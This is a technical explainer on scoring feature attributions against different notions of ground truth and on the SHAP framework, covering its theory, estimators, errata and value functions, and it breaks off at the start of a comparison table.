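# Scoring Feature Attributions Against Ground Truth, and the SHAP Framework

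## Attribution scores and what they can be checked against

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature of an input, that divides credit for a single output of a machine-learning model. The features may be the words of a sentence, the pixels of an image or the columns of a patient record. These attributions are local, meaning they apply to one prediction on one input, so a word that matters a lot in one sentence may matter little in the next. The methods that produce them are called explainers. Most explainers work on an already trained model, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) lists feature attributions among the most common explanations of this kind.

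Suppose a classifier returns the probability that a film review is positive. It returns 0.91 for "The plot drags but the acting is superb" and 0.50 for a review with every word blanked out. An explainer might divide the difference of 0.41 as follows (the figures are made up).

| | The | plot | drags | but | the | acting | is | superb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.25 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.42 |
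| Rank by size | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

"Superb" raised the probability most, and "drags" lowered it most. A token is a unit of text that the model takes in, and here each word is one token. The eight scores add up to 0.41. Only some explainers guarantee what their scores add up to.

Attribution scores can be computed in several ways. The simplest is to take the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, which measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Integrated Gradients averages those gradients along a straight path from a baseline (an input that stands in for absent features, such as a black image) to the actual input, and multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values. Occlusion removes or replaces a part S of the input x and records the change in the output f. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework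 for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) writes this change as f(x) − f(x \ S). Local surrogate methods, of which LIME is the best known, run the model on many perturbed copies of the input, fit a simple model to the outputs, and use its weights as the attribution. The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is the average change in the output when a feature is added to those already present, taken over every order in which the features could be added. The 2017 SHAP framework connects six explainers to this value.

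These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct under its own assumptions about what it means for a feature to be absent. That may be mathematically right, but it does not help someone choose an explainer, and most comparative studies score explainers against an outside reference. Researchers tend to call this reference "ground truth", but they use the term for the answers to three different questions.

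### Information, evidence and reliance

Ground truth may mean the features that carry information about the label, which is a fact about the data. It may also mean the features that people would call evidence for the label, or the features that the model's output depends on (the model's reliance).

Chest X-rays provide a case in which the answers differ. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 radiographs from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On pooled test images from these two, ranking cases by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Anything in the image that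 identifies the hospital therefore carries information about pneumonia. One example is a small metal marker that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the field of view, though no radiologist would call it evidence of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues found good evidence that their pneumonia classifier exploited the hospital an image came from, but they did not establish whether it used the metal marker to do so. They trained the network on sets that divided the pneumonia cases differently between two hospitals. When the cases were evenly divided, it scored 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from a third. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. The heatmaps that highlighted the marker came from a different network, which the researchers had trained to identify the hospital. For that network, an average of about 36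 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty, so the pneumonia classifier could have picked up the hospital from most parts of the image.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested reliance on markers more directly. They swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. The marker style more common among positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping markers had a significantly larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size.

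Suppose a classifier relies mostly on the marker. Information about the label is in the lungs, the marker and much of the rest of the image, while the evidence a doctor would outline is in the lungs. An explainer that assigned all the attribution to the marker would describe this classifier well, but it would score close to zero against a radiologist's outline of the diseased area.

The problem also affects newer datasets. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, trained classifiers for five chest conditions on whole X-rays from a large Spanish collection, then tested them with parts of the image blacked out. For all five conditions, the classifiers did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs showing. The result should be read with some caution, because an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs can be visible outside the lung mask, and the classifiers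 saw nothing like a blacked-out image in training. Even so, a reference consisting of the lungs would be a poor guide to what these models use.

A model can also rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose half the cat photographs and half the dog photographs in a set have a translucent watermark. The watermark doesn't indicate which animal is in the picture, but it alters the brightness of the animal beneath it, so a model that detects the watermark can correct for the change and classify more accurately. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

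Researchers disagree about whether an explainer should give credit to suppressors. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proposal that a feature can count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label, which makes any credit given to a suppressor an error. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead judge an explainer by how well it reflects the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on spurious correlations. By that standard, it is correct to credit a suppressor that the model uses. The disagreement is mostly about what attributions are for. A highlighted suppressor will mislead someone who hopes to learn about a disease from a model's attributions, but someone who wants to predict how the model will behave when the watermark changes needs to know about the suppressor.

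### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Benchmarks usually measure plausibility by checking how well the explanation agrees with what people marked as evidence, as a proxy for how convincing they would find it. Usage varies slightly, and *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025), a study of clinical text, treats plausibility as how well a person understands the explanation. It assumes that passages chosen by medical experts are highly plausible but notes that they may still be unfaithful.

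Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and they name the 2017 SHAP paper among those that do. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it reassures the judge even though it doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction.

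Better user performance with explanations also doesn't show that the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve.

They conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests that rely on human-supplied answers also tend to favour explanations of what the model ought to do, even though a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one. The argument seems persuasive to me against annotations of data, but less so where researchers know the model's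 computation because they wrote the model themselves.

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar distinction in its catalogue of explanation metrics. It treats references from human annotation as tests of plausibility. References derived from how a synthetic dataset was generated can test faithfulness, which DFKI calls fidelity, if the data allow only one route to the right label. DFKI says such datasets do not always meet this condition. It also points out that both kinds of reference assume that a model which predicts accurately has learned the intended evidence. The X-ray classifiers above are a counterexample to this assumption.

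### Scoring an attribution against a reference

Most of the scores used to compare attributions with a reference come from information retrieval and computer vision. They use a reference that marks each feature as relevant or not.

If an annotator marks "acting is superb" in the film review as the evidence for a positive label, the three marked tokens fall at ranks 1, 3 and 6 out of eight by size of attribution, ignoring the sign.

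Precision at k is the share of the k top-ranked features that the annotator marked, and recall at k is the share of the marked features that appear among the top k. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of features in both the top k and the marked set, divided by the number in either. Here the top three tokens are "superb", "drags" and "acting". Two of them are in the annotation, and the union contains four tokens.

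These scores need a cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids choosing one by covering every cut-off in the ranking. The standard way to compute it is average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the marked features. The pointing game uses only the top-ranked feature, which counts as a hit if it lies inside the marked region. The results for the film review are below, next to the average results for a random ordering of the eight tokens.

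| Score | Film review | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 3 | 2/3 | 0.375 |
| Recall at 3 | 2/3 | 0.375 |
| IoU of the top 3 | 2/4 = 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Average precision | (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit in 37.5% of cases |

The same attribution can look respectable or mediocre depending on the metric. An average precision of 0.72 is higher than a precision of 0.67, but it is closer to the score expected by chance. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of annotated text, counts a predicted passage as a match only if its IoU with a marked passage exceeds 0.5, so an IoU of exactly 0.5 is a miss.

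None of these scores accounts for the sign of an attribution unless the researcher builds it in beforehand. "Drags" ranks second because its attribution is large in magnitude, and this lowers the explainer's precision, even though the model was right to count the word against the film. If the tokens are ranked from most positive to most negative instead, "drags" drops to last, the marked tokens move to ranks 1, 2 and 4, and average precision rises from 0.72 to 0.92, with no change to the model or the explainer. Clark and colleagues take absolute values before scoring, which makes sense if the aim is to find whatever matters in either direction, but a paper that does not state its choice omits a detail that can change the result this much.

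The table also leaves out the magnitude of the attributions. Every entry would be the same if "superb" had received 0.26 instead of 0.42. According to DFKI, a common remedy is to add up the attribution on the marked features, often as a share of the total. In the example, using absolute values, that share is 0.58 out of 1.01, or 57%.

The size of the marked area also affects the scores, which is probably the easiest thing to overlook when comparing results across datasets. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) scored explainers by average precision on three annotated collections. Annotators had marked an average of about 10 of 20.5 tokens in the tweets, 5.3 of 27.4 in the sentence pairs and 56 of 835 in the long film reviews. Choosing tokens at random would therefore give a precision of roughly 0.49 on the tweets,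 0.19 on the sentence pairs and 0.07 on the reviews. A score of 0.5 would barely beat chance on the tweets but would be far above it on the reviews.

Atanasova and colleagues also compute each attribution for the correct label, whether or not the model predicted it. When the model is wrong, the score concerns a class the model did not predict. They caution that high agreement does not necessarily show that the attribution explains the prediction, though they expect people to find such explanations easier to follow.

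The pointing game has the same difficulty with large regions. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it for photographs, with a margin of 15 pixels around the marked object to allow for coarse heatmaps. On one standard photo collection, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5%, because photographers tend to put large objects in the middle. Plain gradients scored between 76% and 79%, depending on the network. On a harder subset, with small objects and at least one distracting object in view, the centre scored 42.6% and gradients between 57% and 61%. The game also scores only the top-ranked point, so an explainer gets a hit if that point is on a dog, even if the rest of its attribution is scattered over the grass.

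Rank correlation requires a reference that ranks all the features. Human annotation rarely provides this, but a model with known weights does: *OpenXAI* (2022) uses the coefficients of logistic regression models. The usual measure is Spearman's coefficient, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It equals 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones. Every position counts equally. With eight tokens, swapping the top two lowers ρ from 1 to about 0.98, and so does swapping the bottom two, although most people who read an attribution look only at the first few features. *OpenXAI* therefore includes scores that use only the top k features. Its sign agreement is the share of the attribution's top k features that also appear in the reference's top k with the same sign, and its signed rank agreement also requires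 the same position.

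## How SHAP brought six explainers under the Shapley value

By 2017 researchers had many explainers but little theory of how they were related. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) argued that six of them produce attributions of the same form, and that among all attributions of that form, only the Shapley value combines three desirable properties. They called their framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

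The idea of explaining predictions with Shapley values predates the 2017 paper. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing it into machine learning in 2010 and 2014, and dates its wide adoption to the 2017 paper. Lundberg and Lee had also published a short forerunner in 2016, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, which used the name "expectation Shapley values". It contains much of the same mathematics and states an assumption that the 2017 paper wrongly drops.

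### One form for six explainers

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right. The explanation model g is a simple function that approximates the original model f around one input x. It takes M on/off variables z′ᵢ, one per feature, where 1 means that the feature is present and 0 that it is absent. An explainer is an additive feature attribution method if its explanation model has the form

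g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and φ₀ is the base value that g returns when every feature is absent. In the earlier film review, φ₀ is 0.50 and the φᵢ are the eight word scores. g returns 0.91 with all the words present and 0.49 with "superb" absent, though the classifier might give that shortened review a very different probability.

Comparing g with f requires turning a pattern of ones and zeros back into an input that f accepts. Lundberg and Lee write this mapping as hₓ. The six explainers differ in the mapping they use and in how they find the φᵢ.

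| Explainer | What stands in for an absent feature | How it finds the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | A word count of zero in text; the average of neighbouring pixels in images | Fits a weighted linear model to the outputs for perturbed inputs |
| DeepLIFT | A baseline value chosen by the user | Passes the change in output back through the network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Zero | Works like DeepLIFT with every neuron's baseline activation fixed at zero |
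| Shapley regression values | Nothing; a separate model does without the feature | Averages the change in prediction over all subsets of the other features |
| Shapley sampling values | Values from the training data | Estimates the same kind of average from a sample |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Much the same as Shapley sampling values | Uses a nearly identical sampling approximation |

LIME has the additive form because its local model is linear in the on/off variables. DeepLIFT has it because its scores add up to f(x) − f(r), where r is the baseline input, so φ₀ is f(r). The last three explainers in the table already used Shapley's equations. Shapley regression values are the most laborious of these because they require training a new model for every subset of features, or more than a million models for 20 features. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework, and only the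 part that computes attributions belongs here.

Any list of M numbers fits this definition once someone picks a φ₀ to go with it, so the shared form doesn't show that the six explainers agree or that any of them describes f well. But it allowed Lundberg and Lee to state requirements that apply to all six at once.

### Three properties and one solution

The first requirement, local accuracy, is that the explanation model must match the original model at the input being explained. The base value and the attributions of the features present must therefore add up to f(x). DeepLIFT guarantees this, while LIME does not. NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published three reviews of it. One reviewer thought this requirement was too restrictive.

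Missingness requires that a feature absent from x, such as a blank entry in a patient record, get an attribution of zero, so it has no effect when x has no absent features. All six explainers satisfy it. Missingness is easy to confuse with a different requirement, that a feature the model ignores get zero.

Consistency compares a feature's attributions in two models, f and f′. If adding feature i raises the output of f′ by at least as much as it raises the output of f, whichever other features are present, then the attribution of i for f′ must be at least as large as for f. An explainer without this property could lower a feature's attribution when the model changes to depend on it more.

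Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that only one set of attributions has all three properties, and that these attributions are the Shapley values. Let F be the set of features, all of them present in x, and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. The rule that supplies v(S) is called the value function. In the form of the paper's equation 4, the Shapley value of feature i is

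φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all |F|! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The features before i can be arranged in |S|! ways, and those after it in (|F| − |S| − 1)! ways.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate this with a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 with both. When a patient has both symptoms, the symptoms can be ordered in two ways.

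| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 |

The base value is 0, and 0 + 1 + 1 gives the correct score of 2. But the attributions don't show that each symptom alone gives a score of 5 and that adding the second lowers it by 3. An additive explanation with these values predicts 1 for a patient who has only a fever, while the model gives 5. The theorem allows this mismatch because it requires the explanation to match the model only at x.

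Equation 8, the formula printed with Theorem 1, mistakenly multiplies v(S) − v(S without i), which is zero unless S contains i, by weights that suit only sets without i. For the full set of features, the printed weight includes the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, gives an example with one absent feature out of three, where every printed weight can be calculated. The two present features each add 1 to the output, whichever is added first, so the output is 2, but the printed formula gives each of them ½. The correct weight for a set containing i is (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!, where n is the number of features present in x. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the mistake in their errata, according to *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on their paper.

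More seriously, the theorem is false as stated. It relies on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who proved that the Shapley value is the only way of dividing a game's proceeds that is efficient, strongly monotonic and symmetric. Efficiency corresponds to local accuracy and strong monotonicity to consistency. Symmetry means that two players who contribute equally to every team get equal shares. Lundberg and Lee list symmetry as an assumption in their 2016 paper but omit it in 2017, arguing that consistency implies it.

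The sickness score shows that it doesn't. Suppose an explainer always adds fever first, which gives fever 5 and cough −3. These sum to 2, so local accuracy holds. Consistency also holds, because a new model that gives fever at least as large an effect in every situation also does so when fever comes first. Yet the two symptoms are interchangeable in this model, and their attributions differ by 8. Van Batenburg constructs a similar counterexample and traces the error to a step in the 2017 proof that swaps two features, which is valid only if symmetry is already assumed. He proves the full theorem after restoring symmetry and restricting both symmetry and consistency to the features present in x. Lee, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, includes symmetry among the axioms in a later lecture on Shapley values (Lee, 2022).

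The gap matters in practice if some orderings are more sensible than others. The comment on external information shows that any weighted average over orderings satisfies the printed conditions, and it suggests that unequal weights might sometimes be better. For example, doctors nearly always examine an injured arm before they order an X-ray. The examination tells them a lot then but would add little after an X-ray, so giving both orders equal weight understates what it contributes in practice. For someone debugging a model without such knowledge about the order, equal weights seem a reasonable default.

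Even the repaired theorem only establishes uniqueness for a given value function. In the sickness example, an absent symptom means that the patient doesn't have it, so the base value is 0. If it instead means that the doctor doesn't know whether the patient has it, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the base value is the average score of 3. Knowing that one symptom is present raises the average to 3.5, and each symptom gets −0.5. Both sets of attributions are Shapley values for the same model and patient.

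Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the second kind of value function, where v(S) is the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. This expectation is hard to calculate, so most of their estimators assume that features are independent, which lets them fill in the absent features without regard to the known ones. Some also assume that the model is linear, so they can simply replace each absent feature with its average. Later researchers have disagreed about which value function is appropriate.

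### Kernel SHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for all 2^M subsets of M features. Sampling random orderings of the features reduces this computation. Lundberg and Lee found another way to reduce it by adapting LIME.

LIME chooses g by minimising L + Ω, where L is the weighted squared difference between g and f over a set of perturbed inputs and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Its weights are heuristic and favour perturbed inputs close to the original. Because LIME has the additive form, its fit can satisfy the required properties only if it returns the Shapley values, and with the usual weights it doesn't. Theorem 2 of the 2017 paper gives settings that do: squared loss, no penalty, and a weight for each set S of

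π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This weighting is called the Shapley kernel, and the explainer that uses it is Kernel SHAP. The weights are largest for sets with very few or very many features. With 15 features, a set of one or 14 gets 1,716 times the weight of a set of seven or eight. LIME's weights fall off as more features go missing, whereas the Shapley kernel treats "almost everything absent" and "almost everything present" alike.

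For the empty set and the full set, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The regression must therefore fit these two points exactly, so φ₀ equals v(∅) and all the φ add up to f(x). In practice, the software imposes both conditions as constraints and uses them to eliminate two unknowns.

It isn't obvious why a regression should return an average over orderings. One way to see it is to compare two features, i and j. At the minimum, the weighted errors over all sets containing i must have the same sum as the weighted errors over all sets containing j. Sets that contain both features cancel. What remains is pairs of sets, S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}, where S contains neither feature. The two sets in a pair are the same size, so they have the same weight, and the condition becomes

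Σ π(S ∪ {i}) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) − (φᵢ − φⱼ) ] = 0

So φᵢ − φⱼ is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}). With the Shapley kernel, each size of S, from 0 to M − 2, has the same total weight in this average. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same average. The regression and the formula therefore give the same difference between any two attributions. The constraint also gives them the same total, so every attribution is the same.

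For the sickness score, the constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 2. The other two points, each with only one symptom, both have a score of 5 and equal weight, so the best fit is φ₁ = φ₂ = 1. An ordinary regression that weights all four points equally also has slopes of 1 and 1, but its intercept is 2, so it predicts a score of 4 for the patient with both symptoms, whose actual score is 2.

With more features, the slopes can also differ from the Shapley values. If a model returns 1 when all three of its features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, but its slope in the equally weighted regression is 1/4.

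Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they discovered an equivalent formulation of this result in econometrics while preparing the paper, and *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) credits the regression theorem to Charnes and colleagues in 1988. The proof in the submitted paper was weak. One NIPS reviewer noted that the regression and the Shapley formula are both linear in the model's outputs, so a proof has to show that their coefficients match. The submitted code instead compared the final values for one model. The reviewer later wrote that Lundberg and Lee had corrected the problems raised in the review.

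Kernel SHAP is approximate when it uses only a sample of the subsets, as it must with more than a few dozen features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* notes that the estimates reach the true Shapley values as the sample grows to include every subset. If the value function is additive, far fewer subsets are needed. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of sampling schemes, shows that the estimates are then exact once the sampled subsets provide enough independent equations to determine the unknowns.

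### Faster methods for particular models

Kernel SHAP works on any model because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. An explainer that uses the model's internal structure may need far fewer calculations, and Lundberg and Lee describe several such methods.

**Linear SHAP** applies to a linear model f(x) = Σ wⱼxⱼ + b with independent features. The attribution of feature j is wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ]), its weight times its difference from the average. The base value has to be b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ], the model's average output. The paper gives it as b, but then the base value and attributions don't add up to f(x). For example, if f(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 and the feature averages are 4 and 1, then at x = (5, 3) the output is 20 and the attributions are 2 and 6. The base value must therefore be 12, but b is 1.

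One reviewer asked why the method doesn't return the original weights when the features are already 0 or 1. It doesn't because SHAP measures departures from the average. If a feature has a weight of 2 and is present in 90% of cases, it gets 0.2 when present and −1.8 when absent. These values make sense for explaining why a prediction differs from a typical one, but they will surprise anyone who expects the model's coefficients.

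**Max SHAP** applies to a function that returns the largest of its inputs, which is common inside image networks. In the paper's example, three men take a quiz and together win $1 for each question the highest scorer answers correctly. They get 5, 4 and 0 right, so they win $5. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him. Each happens in half of the orderings, so his Shapley value is $3. The second man adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing if he joins after him, for an average of $2. The third never adds anything and gets $0.

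Max SHAP sorts the M inputs and calculates how likely each one is to raise the maximum, which takes time proportional to M² instead of M × 2^M. The submitted version was wrong when inputs had different baselines. A reviewer gave the example of inputs 10 and 6 with baselines 9 and 0. The second input can never affect the maximum, because the first is at least 9 whether present or absent, but the algorithm gave it an attribution of 3.

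**Deep SHAP** combines Shapley values with DeepLIFT. It calculates Shapley values for each small component of a neural network and divides each value by the difference between the component's input and that input's average. It then multiplies the resulting multipliers together from the output back to the input, much as the chain rule combines derivatives.

The combined result is only approximate. For example, a unit might return x₁ + x₂ − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, with average inputs of 0 standing in for absent ones. At x = (2, 1) the output is 2, and averaging over both orders of adding the inputs gives exact Shapley values of 1.5 and 0.5. Deep SHAP first sums the inputs to get 3, then assigns the whole output of 2 to that sum, which gives a multiplier of 2/3 and attributions of 1.33 and 0.67. These have the right total but understate the difference between the inputs, because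 they don't reflect that the smaller input can't activate the unit on its own.

**Tree SHAP** came after the 2017 paper and applies to decision trees and to ensembles that sum many trees' outputs. A tree sends each input through a series of splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The Shapley values for an ensemble are the sums of those for its trees, so the algorithm can handle one tree at a time. When a split uses an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It tracks all the feature subsets together as it moves down the tree, instead of running separately for each. Sarpong and Commey give the running time as O(TLD²) for T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, so the number of features no longer appears as an exponent.

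This speed has made Tree SHAP popular. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) notes that the widely used xgboost package includes it, but reports criticism that the theory behind the values Tree SHAP estimates is poorly understood. Another common version of Tree SHAP fills in absent features from a background dataset. The two versions use different value functions, so they can return different attributions for the same tree.

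### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a choice of methods that has changed little since the early papers. Researchers calculate exact values where the model's structure allows it, as with trees and linear models, and otherwise estimate them by sampling or regression. Most recent work makes these methods faster or more accurate.

*RelShap* (2026) describes Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, as the same regression as Kernel SHAP with a different rule for choosing which subsets to evaluate. One common version of Kernel SHAP draws subsets in proportion to the Shapley kernel, so with 15 features it draws subsets of size 1 four times as often as subsets of size 7. Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often.

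With n features, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) finds that on the order of n log² n sampled subsets are enough to control the secondary part of the error for Leverage SHAP, compared with n log⁴ n for Kernel SHAP. These are sufficient sample sizes, so they don't prove that Kernel SHAP needs the larger one.

*PolySHAP* (2026) extends the regression with terms for interactions between features. These terms help the regression fit the sampled outputs more closely, and the method still returns one Shapley value per feature.

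For trees, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) compares several implementations on large ensembles trained on five text datasets. The original Tree SHAP took between 27 and 1,707 milliseconds per prediction, while the later Linear TreeSHAP took between 7 and 87. The comparison also checks numerical accuracy by measuring the gap between the model's output and the sum of the attributions and base value. Local accuracy guarantees that an exact implementation has no gap, but a zero gap doesn't prove the attributions are correct, since wrong ones can also add up to the right total. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) notes that researchers also use tree explainers on more complex models, by training a tree ensemble to imitate the model and then explaining the ensemble. The attributions then describe the original model only as well as the trees imitate it.

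### The evidence in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP in three ways, none of which used annotated data.

The first experiment measured how many model evaluations an explainer needs. Lundberg and Lee explained a single prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For each sample size, they repeated the estimate 200 times and plotted the middle 80% of the results for one feature. Kernel SHAP's estimates varied much less than those from sampling feature orderings. LIME's estimates converged to different values.

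This is good evidence that regression is an efficient way to estimate Shapley values, at least for small trees. Lundberg and Lee tested a version that used a debiased lasso, a regression method that favours solutions in which most attributions are zero. That ought to help when a tree uses only 3 of 100 features, but it departs from Theorem 2, which has no penalty. The experiment shows less about LIME, which does not try to estimate Shapley values, but it does show that the choice of kernel matters. In the 2016 version of the experiment, they found that switching from the Shapley kernel to LIME's could reverse the direction of an estimated effect in the tree that used all 10 features.

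A second experiment tested the explainers on a neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Lundberg and Lee used each explainer to identify the pixels that made an image look like an 8 rather than a 3. They then masked 20% of the pixels, chosen from the attributions to turn the 8 into a 3, and measured how much the log odds between the two classes changed on 20 random images. They report that explainers closer to the Shapley values did better, including a version of DeepLIFT that its developers had revised to approximate those values.

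This test scored attributions using the network's own output, so nobody had to decide which pixels should matter. But it was small, covering only 20 images and one pair of digits, and the comparison was uneven. Kernel SHAP and LIME explained the network's final output with 50,000 samples each, while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalised version of the layer before it. Masking also resembles how Kernel SHAP estimates attributions, which may have given it an advantage. LIME was included only because a NIPS reviewer complained that the submitted paper had left it out.

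In the third test, Lundberg and Lee asked participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to divide credit for an output among its inputs. Thirty people did this for the sickness score and 52 for the quiz winnings. The paper reports the most common answer in each group and finds much stronger agreement with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. It doesn't report how many participants gave that answer, which could have been a near-consensus or a modest plurality. Asking people to divide a total also encourages answers that add up to it, which favours explainers with local accuracy.

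One reviewer objected that the two cases were chosen to favour SHAP, and described a case where people's intuition might disagree with it. A unit in an image network responds to a certain pattern and returns zero when the match is too weak. If an image doesn't match, a person might say that no pixel mattered, because the unit returned zero. SHAP may still give positive scores to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the rest. For example, suppose the unit returns 2a − 2b − 1 if that is positive and 0 otherwise, where a and b are both 1 and their baselines are 0. The output is 0 with both inputs or neither, but 1 with a alone. The Shapley values are +0.5 for a and −0.5 for b.

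These scores do describe the unit's behaviour, since removing b would switch it on, so the objection counts more against human intuition as a standard than against SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's justification for the test is also narrower than "human intuition" suggests. They assume that good explanations should agree with those of "humans who understand that model", and they told participants the rule that produced the output so that they would understand it. A participant who gave the third man nothing was therefore judging a known function. People who mark the evidence in a film review or outline a diseased lung usually never see a model, so their answers can't be about how one works.

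## Why there is more than one correct Shapley attribution

Shapley's formula needs an output for every subset of the features, but most trained models can't run on an input with values missing. Someone has to define v(S), the output when only the features in S are known. *InstaSHAP* (2025) reviews the three most popular definitions. In the table below, x_S is the set of known values and R is the set of remaining features.

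| Value function | v(S) | Where the absent values come from |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline | f(x_S, b_R) | One fixed input b |
| Interventional, or marginal | E[f(x_S, X_R)] | Random rows of the data, whatever the known values are |
| Conditional, or observational | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Only those cases that share the known values |

Interventional and conditional values are equal when the features are independent, but can differ greatly when the features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a small model that takes two binary features and returns the first, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 1 half of the time. The input to explain is (1, 1), and the single baseline is (0, 0).

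| Known features | Single baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Attribution of x₁** | **1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Attribution of x₂** | **0** | **0** | **0.25** |

The interventional and conditional columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. The interventional calculation draws x₁ from the data regardless of x₂, so the average output stays at 0.5. The conditional calculation uses only cases where x₂ is 1, and in all of them x₁ is also 1, so the output is 1. In the conditional calculation, x₂ therefore adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.25.

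Each pair of attributions is the Shapley value of its own column, so the repaired SHAP theorem can't be used to choose between them. Anyone who builds a benchmark that labels x₁ relevant and x₂ irrelevant has therefore rejected the conditional value function. An explainer that computes conditional values perfectly will lose points on that benchmark.

### Where SHAP's definition and its software part

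In the example, the conditional definition that Lundberg and Lee chose gives attributions of 0.25 and 0.25, while Kernel SHAP, which assumes independent features, gives 0.5 and 0. More sampling would not remove the difference, because Kernel SHAP's estimates converge to different values.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the value function that each explainer's developers proposed with the one that the explainer's algorithm approximates.

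| Explainer | Proposed | Approximated |
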